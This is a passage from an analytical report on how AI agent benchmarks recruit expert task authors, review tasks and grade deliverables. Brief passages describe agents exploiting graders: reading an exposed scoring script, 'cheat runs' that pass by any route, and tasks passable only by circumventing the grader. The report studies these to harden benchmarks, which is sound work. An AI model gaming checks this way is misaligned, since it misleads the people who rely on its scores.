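A *domain expert* here is someone who does the work for a living, or did until recently, and can tell whether another person's deliverable is fit to use. An author must also be able to describe a piece of work so completely that one stranger can do it and another can grade it, a skill few jobs teach. Recruiters cannot observe either quality directly, so they look for signs of it.

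Patwardhan and colleagues set unusually detailed rules for who could write GDPval's tasks. Applicants needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. Fewer than 10 percent of applicants became authors, and they had 14 years of experience on average. Each occupation had at least five authors, from companies of different sizes and in different places.

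ByteDance's *Xpertbench* (2026), a collection of 1,346 open-ended tasks in fields such as finance, law and education, required task writers to have only three years of practice. They also had to take an exam in their subject and complete a trial task, which a senior annotator reviewed. For JobBench, Li and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website where researchers find study participants, and through Upwork, where they accepted only people with a job success rate above 90 percent.

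| Sign of expertise | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Years of practice | GDPval (at least 4), Xpertbench (at least 3) | Whether the person is good at the job or up to date |
| Past employers | APEX-Agents (McKinsey, Morgan Stanley, Disney) | Whether other firms work the same way |
| Interview and background check | GDPval | Whether the person can write a task |
| Subject exam | Xpertbench | Whether the person can finish a long project |
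| Trial task | Xpertbench | Whether the quality lasts |
| Clients' ratings | JobBench | Whether the clients had high standards |

A trial task is probably the best of these signs, because it samples the work the author will be paid to do. Accepting fewer than one applicant in ten doesn't by itself show that the standard is strict, because the rate also depends on who applied. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of tasks written by strictly and loosely vetted authors, so we don't know how much the extra vetting improves a benchmark.

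The phrase "industry expert" can cover many kinds of people. Sun and colleagues use it for the more than 250 contributors to ALE, yet most of the 118 affiliations they list are universities, alongside banks, software firms and two high schools. An academic who designs proteins is the right person to write a protein-design task, but would be a poor choice for one about factory tooling. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 tasks with five linked assignments each, also counts PhD researchers among its "industry experts". Its task writers cover only work from their own role, which is a sensible rule when credentials vary this much.

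### What the author supplies

A complete task has five parts that depend on knowledge of the work:

- *Instructions* that describe the deliverable as a manager or client would.
- *Input files* of the kind a person in the job would have.
- *A reference output*, which also proves that somebody can do the task.
- *A rubric* or other marking rule, including how much error is tolerable and which faults are fatal.
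- *A time estimate* for a competent professional.

An engineer then has to turn this material into a task that runs. For ALE, engineers install the software, write code that puts the machine into the same starting state every time, and write the scoring program. They also try the task themselves and send it back to the expert if a file is missing or the logic has a gap. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk by two of the benchmark's makers, describes turning professional intent into a gradable task as the hard part of the project, harder than collecting prompts.

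One ALE task shows how an author uses both kinds of knowledge. The agent must write the instructions that guide a computer-controlled cutting machine. Many different cutting paths are correct, so comparing the agent's path with the expert's would mark good work as wrong. Someone who knows machining can specify that the tool must never collide with anything and the finished part must have the right shape. The engineer supplies a script that runs the agent's path through a commercial machining program, checks for collisions and compares the resulting surface with a hidden reference.

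In software benchmarks, one person can write both the task and its solution. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 changes to code projects from engineers in the freelance network Toptal. An author first submits a short draft with the exact version of the code, the request and a marking plan. A reviewer must approve this draft before the author builds anything. The author then writes a solution and confirms that it earns full marks while the unchanged code earns none. The median request is only 148 words long, although the median solution changes 471 lines.

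Even experienced engineers often fail to write acceptable tasks. Thirty-nine people contributed to ExpertCrowd-SWE, but the final tasks come from only 17 of them. The recorded reasons for rejecting tasks include four reference solutions that the author had never tested, three weak or broken graders and one impossible task.

*AcademiClaw* (2026) is a benchmark written by students, whose reviewers cut 230 submissions to 80. Of the 150 they removed, 57 had defective rubrics, 34 had ambiguous prompts or did not specify the deliverable, 28 were trivial or ill-posed, and 13 needed an environment that nobody could reproduce. The other 18 were in fields that already had enough tasks. Defective rubrics were the most common problem, which suggests that knowing how to do a task does little to prepare someone to write a rubric for it. Professionals who assess other people's work every week may do better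 than these students did.

Time estimates are the least dependable of the five parts. The experts who wrote GDPval's tasks reported how long each had taken them to complete, and reviewers from the same occupation corrected obvious errors. GDPval then multiplied the hours by median wages to give each task a dollar value, so any error in the hours also affects the dollar value. In APEX-Agents, experts carried out 96 tasks that were new to them in an average of 1.37 hours. The estimates for those tasks averaged 1.70 hours, about 24 percent too high. (APEX-Agents reports 33 percent, but that figure compares the measured time with the average estimate for the whole benchmark.) A claim that agents can do "two-hour tasks" may therefore describe work that takes a professional less than two hours.

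### How Mercor built APEX-Agents

Vidgen and colleagues at Mercor, which runs a marketplace for expert labour, began by asking 227 professionals from that marketplace how they spend their time. The respondents were 58 financial and investment analysts, 77 management consultants and 92 lawyers, with 10.8 years of experience on average. They spent 47 percent of their time on the core activities of the job, 28 percent on meetings and other communication, and the rest on administration, learning and unproductive time. The researchers sorted the descriptions of core work into 18 categories and gave the results to the people who would write the tasks.

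The next step was to create the 33 simulated client projects, or "worlds": ten in investment banking, eleven in management consulting and twelve in law. For each world, experts wrote a scenario inspired by projects they had worked on. In one, a consulting firm must plan a wellness company's five-year expansion into foreign markets. A team of professionals then took roles such as partner, associate and analyst, while one expert played the customer. They carried out the project over five to ten days, emailing one another, doing research, agreeing on what to deliver, and producing the spreadsheets, reports and slides from scratch. Most worlds involve only fictional organisations, but nine place real companies in fictional situations.

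Experts wrote tasks for a world only after it was complete, between 8 and 20 per world. They wrote 160 tasks for each profession, and every task needs the files that the team had left behind. For each task, the expert also wrote a rubric and a reference output, then marked the output by hand to confirm that it matched the rubric. Mercor turned off web search to make results reproducible, so each world had to contain everything its tasks required. Altogether, 256 experts with an average of 12.9 years of experience worked on scenarios, worlds, tasks and reviews.

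The order matters because it affects which files the agent gets. An author who starts from a question will gather the files that answer it, so an agent can assume that every file is relevant. In APEX-Agents, people made the files to finish a project. Most of them are irrelevant to any given task, and the two that matter may be in different folders under unhelpful names. A task writer can't tidy this up without rewriting the project. Starting with the project is also efficient, since a team's ten days of work supplies about 15 tasks on average.

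The disadvantage is that those 15 or so tasks share whatever was odd about the project. If a team built its valuation model in an unusual way, that affects every task that uses the model. The benchmark's 480 tasks draw on only 33 independent pieces of background.

The survey also shows how closely the tasks match the work. Legal research takes 25 percent of lawyers' core time and makes up a similar share of the law tasks (47 of 160, or 29 percent). Consultants spend 15 percent of their core time preparing and giving presentations, yet only six of the benchmark's 480 tasks require the agent to create or edit a slide deck, while 422 have a message as the deliverable. Although experts told Mercor what their jobs involve, the tasks are still weighted towards work that ends in a short, checkable answer.

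### Whether expert authors make a test of the profession

"Experts wrote it, so it tests the profession" is a tempting argument, but it needs more than genuine experts. It also assumes that:

1. these authors work in the way that others in the profession do;
2. they write down everything a competent person would need;
3. they choose tasks because the job calls for them;
4. the content comes from their own knowledge, not from an AI model.

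An author who has spent ten years at one bank may treat that bank's template as the correct one. This could easily happen with ALE's rule about using the software that experts would choose. Sun and colleagues say, for example, that architects would typically turn a flat drawing into a 3D model with SolidWorks or Rhino rather than AutoCAD, but an architect whose firm uses AutoCAD might disagree.

Professionals differ about what good work is. In GDPval, two graders from the same occupation who judged the same deliverable agreed 71 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. This doesn't show that their employers caused the disagreement. A benchmark maker could test that by asking experts at several firms to write instructions and a rubric for the same assignment, then grading one set of deliverables with all the rubrics. None appears to have published such a test.

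Benchmarks usually guard against this by using many authors. *Xpertbench* accepts at most three prompts from each person. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, 17 people wrote an average of almost six tasks each. This probably does limited harm, because the tasks cover 87 projects and an agent can see which conventions to follow from a project's existing code. A rubric for a consulting memo can't be corrected against a similar outside standard.

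Experts also leave things out because they no longer notice that they know them. The public GDPval tasks had been through several rounds of review, yet professionals grading them rated 8.3 percent as underspecified and 2.7 percent as overspecified, so authors said too little about three times as often as they said too much. The true rate of underspecification may be higher, because a grader with the same training as the author will fill in what the instructions omit. AcademiClaw's reviewers similarly rejected 34 submissions for ambiguity or a missing specification.

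Some gaps are legitimate, however, because working out what nobody has said is part of many jobs. Vrdoljak and colleagues allow a task to depend on an unwritten convention if the agent could discover it by reading the code, but not on a fact that appears nowhere in the project. The same rule would work for an office task. An agent can reasonably be expected to notice that all the firm's earlier reports give figures in thousands of dollars, but not to know about a client's unrecorded dislike of pie charts.

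The most doubtful assumption is that authors choose tasks because the job calls for them, since many benchmark makers openly ask for difficult tasks instead. *Xpertbench* instructs its experts to favour tasks that leading models would seldom pass. Mercor let its task authors run drafts through GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro and revise them in response. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected their final 100 tasks for difficulty, and encouraged authors to combine two kinds of work in a task because one is usually too easy. This selection doesn't depend on pay, since AcademiClaw's unpaid students still had to confirm that an agent had already failed each task.

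Suppose an agent can do 80 of 100 typical tasks in some job, and an author keeps all 20 that it fails but only 10 that it passes. The agent will score 33 percent on the resulting benchmark instead of 80 percent, even though every task is real, typical and written by an expert.

Choosing tasks this way could also lower the scores of the models that the authors tried. In APEX-Agents, the three models available to the authors scored 18.3 or 18.4 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which the authors did not have, led with 24.0 and 23.0 percent. This is weak evidence of such an effect, because both leaders were newer than the models the authors had from the same companies, and Grok 4, which they also lacked, scored only 15.2 percent. A benchmark maker could test for the effect by having some authors write tasks without access to any model and comparing the two sets of tasks.

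Selecting tasks for difficulty has a reasonable defence, because tasks that every model passes don't show which model is better. Vrdoljak and colleagues point to DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, on which four leading models scored within 0.9 points of one another. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four span 34.8 points. The two benchmarks also differ in their harnesses and marking, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. As with GDPx, selecting for difficulty helps to rank models but not to estimate how much of a job they can do. *Xpertbench* tries to serve both purposes by also requiring that tasks be typical and frequent in the profession. That was feasible when models failed at plenty of ordinary work, but as models improve, task writers will have to look further from ordinary work to find failures.

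### Authors who use AI

An expert may have written only part of a task that carries their name, and benchmarks differ widely in how much AI help they allow. Vrdoljak and colleagues let task authors use AI to set up the software environment but not to come up with the task or solve it. *Continual Learning Exam* requires authentic input files instead of AI-generated ones. For JobBench, an author sketches the scenario, difficulties, deliverables and applicable standards. AI tools then help expand the sketch into instructions, files and rubrics, and the annotation platform logs how people use them. ALE's submission website offers AI tools for refining proposals. In *Xpertbench*, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts each rubric from the prompt and the expert's reference answer, and experts then rework the draft.

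The risk depends on which part the model writes. If it drafts a description of an expert's finished project, the expert can easily spot a mistake. Omissions from a rubric are harder to notice. A model may list the qualities that models tend to produce and leave out the one consideration that a senior lawyer would look for first, and an expert who starts from a plausible list may not notice the omission. Models would then score well partly because another model set the standard. Invented input files carry a similar risk, since a model that makes up a set of accounts will probably make them more orderly than real ones.

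How often these things happen is unknown. JobBench's three stages of checks passed 71 percent of its candidate tasks, but they also removed tasks for reasons unrelated to AI, so the 29 percent that failed doesn't measure the harm. Bans are also hard to enforce, because an author working at home can paste a model's text into the form. Usage logs like JobBench's could show how much of each task came from a person. It would be useful to know whether models score higher on the tasks written with the most AI help.

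### The case for other authors

Recruiting practitioners is slow and expensive, and the rejected submissions show that many of them write poor tasks. Researchers and engineers can write the marking code as well as the task. For *AgencyBench* (2026), 20 people, including AI researchers, AI practitioners and software developers, wrote 138 tasks along with the deliverables, rubrics and executable scripts for marking them. Researchers and engineers also know how agents behave, which helps them foresee shortcuts, and for programming tasks they are practitioners themselves. The case for using them is weaker when a task is further from their own work, because a software developer who writes a nursing task has to guess what a nurse would consider dangerous.

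Models can produce tasks in much larger numbers, with experts correcting the results. In *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026), models play the staff of an invented organisation. They hold meetings, delegate assignments to assistant agents, review the work and ask for revisions. One simulation of a financial-modelling firm added 470 documents to the 27 starting files over 181 simulated days. The researchers then take an assignment from this activity, along with the files the employee could see at the time, and edit it into a task. As in APEX-Agents, the files exist before the task does, but people don't have to spend ten days role-playing to produce them.

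The resulting benchmark has 406 tasks from 23 organisations, averaging 45 input files each. A language model drafts the rubrics, and a second model-based review checks them for errors and omissions. During construction, 71 domain experts commented on whether the tasks were realistic, clear and feasible, proposed changes to the rubrics, and rated the importance of each criterion.

Wei and colleagues offer an indirect test of whether such tasks resemble real work. They trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on data from their simulations and tested it on other people's benchmarks. Its score rose from 65.8 to 73.7 on a set of GDPval tasks and from 9.4 to 19.4 percent on APEX-Agents. These gains suggest that the simulated work has something in common with the experts' tasks. But the largest gain, from 42.3 to 63.6 percent, came on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and the training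 data also included demonstrations by a more capable model. Much of the improvement may therefore reflect general skill with files and tools, so it is weak evidence that the simulated firms behave like real ones.

An expert who reads a draft task can point out an implausible number or a wrong criterion, but will find it harder to notice that the draft omits a whole kind of problem, such as the client who sends the wrong file and insists that it is the right one. Practitioners know about such problems from dealing with them, while a model's training covers only those that somebody has written about. This is the clearest advantage of having experts write tasks instead of correcting drafts, but it holds only if the benchmark's makers let them choose tasks from their own work rather than have them search for tasks that will defeat the latest model.

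## Expert review: what is checked before release

Even an author with ten years of experience in a job can write a rubric that only their own method satisfies, or forget to attach a spreadsheet. *Review* means that people other than the author check the task before release. Benchmark makers use the word for four activities: reading the task, solving it independently, running agents on it and inspecting their failures, and examining the rubric or other grader. Each can find faults that the others miss, so the label "expert-reviewed" means little unless the makers explain what the experts did.

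### Four ways to check a task

Suppose, as an invented example, that ALE's mould-simulation task had gone to review with six faults. The table shows how the checks differ in their chance of finding them.

| Fault | Reading | Solving | Running agents | Examining the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mould engineers would never need this analysis | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The specification omits a cooling temperature | Possible | Likely | Possible | Unlikely |
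| The software licence on the test machine has expired | Unlikely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely |
| The reference results come from a run with the wrong pressure | Unlikely | Likely | Possible | Possible |
| The agent can open the folder of correct results | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Possible |
| A guess at the part's weight earns the same credit as a measurement | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |

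Reading a task takes the least effort of any check and is the natural way to find an implausible scenario, an ambiguous request or an answer left in the instructions. But it can't show whether the task's environment and grader work. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and then looked for good tasks among them. In four tasks from a benchmark called GAIA2, the converted version never triggered the events that the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. Reading the instructions would not have revealed this. Readers who know the profession may also overlook missing facts, just as task authors do.

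Solving a task gives much better evidence that it is possible, as long as the solver hasn't seen the reference output. For *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026), two people independently completed each of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications. The solvers also checked whether the rubric captured the intended result and weighted each part of the work sensibly.

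The drawback is the time this takes. The OSWorld tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, so the double check probably required several hundred hours. GDPval's 1,320 tasks average 8.6 hours by their writers' estimates, and solving each one again would take about 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. In GDPval, a reviewer from the occupation instead judges whether a colleague could complete the task, and need not do it themselves.

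A random sample can replace much of this work. If solvers find no broken task in a sample of 100, the makers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of all the tasks are broken. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that makers replay such a sample, drawn from each type of task, before release. Tasks can still break after solvers have checked them. The paper gives examples of tasks on the open web that became impossible because they relied on search engines that had stopped working or pages that blocked automated visitors.

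**Running agents** is the only one of the four checks that shows how agents behave, and they often do things no author expected. *HealthAgentBench* (2026), a set of healthcare tasks, ran several leading agents on each task and checked the transcripts for unintended shortcuts, such as a scoring script left where the agent could read it, and for tasks where the grader accepted only one of several reasonable answers. Tasks with either problem went back for redesign.

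Some benchmark developers automate part of this inspection. For *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of personal consumer tasks, one model attempts each task and another attributes each failure to the rubric, the instructions, the environment or the first model's limits. The second model proposes corrections, and people decide whether to adopt them.

Inspection is essential because a failure has no obvious cause. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, studied the production record of Terminal-Bench 3, a set of command-line tasks. Of 639 scored tasks, there were 125 that no agent had passed honestly. To find out why, they combined the agents' records with three kinds of control run:

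- An *oracle run* executes the author's reference solution, which the grader should accept.
- A *nop run* submits nothing, which the grader should reject.
- In a *cheat run*, an agent has instructions to pass by any route it can find.

The reference solution failed in 14 of the 125 tasks. In another 8, infrastructure caused at least half of the agents' failures, and in one of these, all 18 attempts broke down before the agent had done any substantive work. Four tasks could be passed only by getting around the grader, and for 21 there was too little evidence to show that a solution existed. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues accept the remaining 78 as candidates for real difficulty. Even this is a modest claim, because the reference solution had run only once for 53 of them. Shi and colleagues, working with more than 30 benchmarks, also rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidate tasks as broken.

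These high rates are partly due to looking at the hardest tasks. If five of 100 tasks are broken and agents solve 75 of the 95 sound ones, 25 tasks remain unsolved, and a fifth of those are broken. If better agents solve 90 of the sound tasks, only ten remain, and half of those are broken. A benchmark maker who keeps only the tasks that agents fail therefore needs more careful review than one who samples ordinary work, and the need grows as agents improve.

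**Reviewers can examine the grader** by reading its rubric or by submitting work whose proper score they already know. Reading the rubric can show them that a criterion is wrong, missing or excludes a sound method. *AgenticVBench* (2026), which covers video post-production, tested its scorer with both correct and deliberately deceptive submissions. *OSWorld 2.0* describes a fault that such tests can reveal. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would also pass.

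Neither method finds good answers that no reviewer thought of. An expert who would solve the problem the same way as the author is likely to approve a rubric that wrongly fails other approaches. A second solver, or an agent that takes an unexpected approach, is more likely to reveal the mistake, which is a good reason to combine the checks.

### The five gates of Agents' Last Exam

ALE has one of the most elaborate published procedures. Sun and colleagues describe five gates:

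1. *Sourcing.* An advisory committee helps to recruit specialists for each field. Most of its 15 members work at universities.
2. *Submission.* An expert uploads a past project through a website and must supply a description, the input files, the software, the expected deliverable and a method of evaluation.
3. *First-pass review.* Reviewers give a verdict of the kind academic conferences use: major revision, minor revision, borderline accept, accept or strong accept. A proposal that needs revision goes back to the expert.
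4. *Implementation.* Engineers build the task and do a dry run, returning it to the expert if something is missing.
5. *Final review.* An expert committee checks that the reference output is correct, that the scoring tolerances are neither too tight nor too loose, and that the agent receives enough information to finish.

The first two gates are mainly for collecting and completing material, and the third is a check by reading. In the fourth, an engineer solves the task in a dry run. The engineer would notice if Moldex3D crashed but might miss an absurd clamping force. The final committee has the professional knowledge to spot that force, but it checks the expert's result and doesn't necessarily repeat the project. No gate requires agents to attempt the task. Agent runs on the public tasks could still expose faults afterwards, but only if someone considers whether the failures come from the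 tasks themselves.

Of ALE's 1,490 task instances, 960 were external submissions and 530 were commissioned. Sun and colleagues also give 960 as the number of distinct workflows, so one of the two descriptions may be imprecise. At publication, 150 instances were public, 1,017 were private and 323 had not yet undergone quality control.

The reviewed benchmark therefore had 1,167 instances. The other 323, or 22 percent of the headline total, had not yet completed the final review, in which the committee confirms the reference outputs. A wrong reference output would make a sound deliverable fail. The 323 may turn out to be good, but some will presumably need changes, and some may never be admitted.

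This affects claims about the benchmark's size and about how many tasks cover each subfield. It doesn't affect the scores that Sun and colleagues published, which come from the public tasks, or the claim that ALE covers all 55 of its subfields, since each has at least one public task. A reader comparing ALE with GDPval's 1,320 tasks, all of which were reviewed, should use the smaller number.

### How four other benchmarks organise review

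GDPval relies on repeated expert review. OpenAI's models first screened each submission for problems such as missing files, work not done mainly on a computer, or tasks that seemed to take only five minutes. Task writers could ignore this advice. Each task then received at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked it against the project's rules. Someone from the occupation judged whether it was typical of the work and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. A third expert then gave the writer feedback until the task met the standard.

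Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts rated the quality of the full set at 4.55 out of 5 on average, but the lowest-rated task got 2. Quality may be uneven because the last reviewer acts more like an editor than a judge, and someone who has spent several rounds improving a task has an interest in seeing it finished.

*AgencyBench* has 138 tasks, written by its 20 authors and reviewed by a separate panel of four experts. The panel checked the accuracy of the descriptions, the level of difficulty and the set-up of the environment. All four experts had to approve each task. If any of them objected, the task went back for revision and the panel evaluated it again.

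Models drafted the tasks and rubrics for OfficeTown, and Wei and colleagues engaged 71 experts to correct them. The experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 rubric criteria, and made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, or about 12 for every 100 criteria. They therefore did more than approve what the models had written. But the count doesn't measure how many faults they missed, and a plausible criterion is easy to approve without close scrutiny when a task has 30 of them.

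The final OfficeTown benchmark also differs from what the experts saw. Only models reviewed 12 of its 406 tasks. For the other 394, Wei and colleagues adapted some tasks and rubrics after the experts had finished, and selected which criteria to keep without a new round of human review. The candidate tasks averaged about 31 criteria each, compared with 12 in the final tasks. An expert's opinion that a particular criterion is correct still holds after these cuts, but an opinion that the rubric covers everything important may not, because a criterion it depended on may have been removed. Wei and colleagues deserve credit for disclosing these changes, which few benchmark makers do.

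In *Continual Learning Exam*, a review agent first checks each draft for invented input files, leaked answers and criteria that nobody could verify, then attempts the task through the same interface as the agents under test. It gives one of five verdicts, from strong accept to reject. Drafts rated accept or higher go to two randomly assigned people, who review them independently and must both agree to admit the task.

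This procedure combines an agent run with human reading, which saves people from spending time on drafts that don't work. But an average task has 200 input files and 134 criteria, and even two people who open every file will have trouble keeping all of it in mind. The review agent may also make the same mistakes as the models tested later. If it misreads an instruction the way most models do, it could report a clear task as faulty, or miss a fault because its mistake happened to lead to the expected answer.

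The number of reviewers is a poor measure of how well a benchmark was checked. Three reviews of the kind GDPval used would produce very different evidence from three independent attempts at a task. Three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified, yet faults still emerged after its release.

### What makes a reviewer independent

Extra reviewers help most when they make different mistakes. If each of *n* reviewers has a chance *d* of noticing a fault, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. Five such reviewers who each notice half of the faults would together miss about 3 percent. If all five tend to miss the same faults, they may do no better than a single reviewer, who misses half.

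As a rough test, suppose every GDPval draft had been underspecified, and five independent reviewers had each caught half of the cases and had them corrected. Only about 3 percent of the tasks would have stayed underspecified, but the professionals who graded the benchmark put the figure at about 8 percent. Part of the difference may come from tasks with only three reviews, reviewers who were looking for other problems, or graders with stricter standards. But the reviewers probably tended to miss the same things, or each caught well under half.

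GDPval's reviewers probably shared blind spots because of how they were chosen. The benchmark's makers promoted authors who had written consistently good tasks, trained them, and later let the best of them choose and mentor further reviewers. This is a sensible way to find people who can recognise a good task, and OpenAI's researchers continued to check what the reviewers approved. But it also passes one group's idea of a good task from person to person, and an outsider might have questioned a convention that everyone in the project accepted.

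Four conditions would make a review more independent:

- *The reviewer doesn't know who wrote the task.* A famous employer on the author's CV can make an odd instruction look like expertise. Random assignment, as in *Continual Learning Exam*, prevents authors from choosing friendly reviewers but doesn't by itself hide anyone's name.
- *The reviewer comes from another firm.* A colleague of the author may share the firm's habits and not notice them in the task.
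- *An approval and a rejection earn the same pay.* A reviewer paid for each accepted task has a reason to accept. Paying for each fault creates the opposite problem, so an hourly rate is probably best. Patwardhan and colleagues state that their experts were well compensated for their time and experience, which doesn't settle whether the verdict affected anyone's pay.
- *The reviewer can reject a task outright.* Otherwise a hopeless idea may go through revision after revision until people tire of objecting.

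Reviewers who belong to the research team also have a conflict of interest, since they need the benchmark to exist. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), two of the paper's own authors reviewed every task. They worked independently and applied a strict rule, accepting a task only if both were satisfied on every criterion, but they were still judging material for their own publication.

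*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on web-based business software, makes rejection easier by splitting review between two roles. A domain expert called the Challenger looks for faults and ranks them by severity. A senior Refiner then accepts the task, rejects it or sends it back with exact instructions for revision. Because the Challenger's job is to find problems, a harsh report counts as good work. Only 45 percent of the candidate tasks were kept.

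Reviewers who have no contact with a task's author may mistake an unfamiliar but sound practice for an error, and a conversation could settle in minutes what would otherwise take two rounds of written comments. Benchmark makers can keep reviews independent and still allow such conversations by collecting the reviewers' verdicts before they talk to the author. In *Terminal-Bench-LILT* (2026), a multilingual set of command-line tasks, the final human reviewer repeats the first human review independently instead of just checking that the author made the requested changes. This second review can catch faults that the first reviewer missed or that the revisions introduced.

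### Whether every reviewer should have to agree

Requiring every reviewer to approve a task is very effective at keeping out faulty ones. If a single reviewer would approve a faulty task 40 percent of the time, four independent reviewers would all approve it less than 3 percent of the time.

Requiring several reviewers to agree can change what kind of work a benchmark contains. Suppose half of the draft tasks are clear-cut, half depend on professional judgement, and all are sound. Each reviewer approves 98 percent of the clear-cut tasks but only 80 percent of the judgement tasks, because professionals sometimes disagree about what a good answer looks like. Judgement tasks then make up 45 percent of the accepted set with one reviewer, and 31 percent when four reviewers must all approve.

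The panel for *AgencyBench* returns disputed tasks for revision instead of discarding them, but revision can also remove the need for judgement. For example, four lawyers may disagree about a task that asks whether a client should settle a lawsuit. If the author changes it to ask for the main arguments on each side, all four will probably approve, but the agent no longer has to advise the client. This problem is probably small in *AgencyBench*, where most tasks involve programming, and larger in a benchmark of law or management.

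Some benchmarks deliberately exclude judgement from their tasks. *ProSoftArena* (2026), a benchmark of professional software, requires instructions that lead to a single valid solution, and at least two experts check each task for this. *OSWorld 2.0* made the instructions more specific or dropped the task when the range of acceptable results could not be defined. Such rules are defensible when a program does the marking, because it would otherwise reject good work. But they add to the bias towards checkable work that the choice of tasks already introduces.

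The best rule depends on what the reviewers disagree about. If one reviewer shows that a necessary file is missing or that a sound deliverable would fail, the makers should hold the task back, even if everyone else likes it. If the reviewers only prefer different answers, the makers can keep the task and widen the rubric to accept every defensible answer. Wei and colleagues make this easier by asking reviewers to record separate decisions on the task and its rubric, and to look for valid alternative solutions and needless restrictions.

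Reviewers would still disagree about some tasks after that. Benchmark makers could publish those tasks separately, with the reviewers' reasons, because tasks on which competent professionals disagree are useful for studying how agents handle questions of judgement, even if they are a bad basis for a pass rate.

### What makers should publish about review

A reader can't repeat the review of a private task, so the makers' account of it is often the only evidence available. A useful account would cover the following:

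- *Who reviewed the tasks.* This includes their occupations, whether they had also written tasks, and how the makers paid them. Wei and colleagues also asked reviewers how well they knew the assigned work. In 98.9 percent of 1,011 answers, they were familiar or very familiar with it, though people may overrate themselves.
- *How much work they did.* The number of reviews per task means more alongside the hours spent and the kind of check. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* gives about 32 hours for each of its two reviewers.
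- *How many tasks they accepted, and why they rejected the rest.* The reviewers of *Terminal-Bench-LILT* rejected about 25 percent of tasks and those of *SaaS-Bench* 55 percent, but the higher figure could reflect stricter reviewers or worse drafts. Reasons help to distinguish the two. Terminal-Bench 3's maintainers closed 555 submissions without accepting them, most often because the tasks were too easy, which is no sign of bad workmanship.
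- *How often the reviewers disagreed.* The useful figure is the one from before any discussion or revision. A unanimity rule ends with full agreement by design, so the final vote contains no information about how contentious the tasks were.
- *What changed.* The makers should give the number of recommendations and the number they adopted, and identify any edits that came after the last human review.
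- *What nobody reviewed.* ALE's 323 pending instances and OfficeTown's 12 tasks without human review are good examples of disclosure.

For tasks that no agent has passed, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues would add the results of control runs, starting with proof that the reference solution works and an empty submission fails.

Publishing these figures has few drawbacks. The number of tasks rejected for each reason reveals very little about private tasks, although makers may worry that descriptions of the rejected tasks would give private ones away. A low acceptance rate might also embarrass a company that sells expert work, but readers could help by treating it as a sign of candour.

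These items describe effort, and a diligent review can still be ineffective. Makers could measure effectiveness by planting known faults, such as a missing file or a wrong reference value, in a sample of sound tasks and putting those tasks through the normal review. If reviewers caught 18 of 20 missing files but only 6 of 20 wrong reference values, the makers would know to spend further review time on solving tasks independently instead of rereading them.

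## Grading: telling good work from bad

Even a sound task needs a grader that can recognise good work. A *false fail* occurs when the grader rejects a deliverable that a competent professional would accept, and a *false pass* occurs when it accepts one that a competent professional would reject. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 10 percent of good deliverables and wrongly passes 2 percent of bad ones, and an agent completes 5 percent of its tasks correctly. The reported score is 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.4 percent. Nearly a third of those passes are bad work, even though the score is close to the true rate. For an agent that completes 90 percent of its tasks correctly, the same grader reports 81 percent, and almost all of its mistakes are false fails.

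Programs, human experts and model judges all make both mistakes, but for different reasons.

### Programs that check the result

Sun and colleagues grade with programs wherever they can. In the published code for Agents' Last Exam (ALE), programs grade 93.2 percent of the workflows and model judges grade the rest. The researchers distrust model judges because a new version of the judge could change the leaderboard's order without anyone noticing, and because asking a model whether a result looks right does little to distinguish correct work from nearly correct work. Anyone with a saved deliverable can also rerun the grading program on it for free.

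In the task about a computer-controlled cutting machine, for example, the grading program samples 10,000 points on the surface of the part. It gives 70 percent of the credit for the share of points within 0.3 mm of the reference and 30 percent for the share within 2 mm. If 60 percent of the points are within 0.3 mm and 90 percent are within 2 mm, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.69. But if the tool collides with anything, the score is zero.

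Sun and colleagues call this rule *gate-and-score*, and it is ALE's most common way of combining checks. A deliverable that fails the gate, a yes-or-no precondition, gets zero, and one that passes gets a graded score. The rule stops an agent from earning credit for something that only resembles a finished job. Checking for collisions is a good gate because a collision can wreck the machine, however accurate the part would have been.

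ALE's orchestral transcription task has a more questionable gate. The agent receives a recording and a brief that gives the piece, the composer, the tempo and the 27 instruments. It must write out the music in Dorico, a program for engraving scores, and deliver three files:

- a PDF of the full score;
- a MIDI file, which stores the notes as data that music software can play;
- a screenshot of the score open in the notation program.

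If any of the three is missing, even just the screenshot, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the program matches the tracks in the agent's MIDI file with those in a reference file, aligns the notes to a common time grid and compares them. Pitch and rhythm count for 30 percent each, dynamics for 20 percent, and the choice of instruments and the layout of the score for 10 percent each. An agent that got 90 percent for pitch, 80 for rhythm, 50 for dynamics, 100 for instruments and 70 for layout would score 78 percent.

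Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on this task. It exported a MIDI file, but there was no confirmed PDF or screenshot, so the score doesn't measure how many notes were right.

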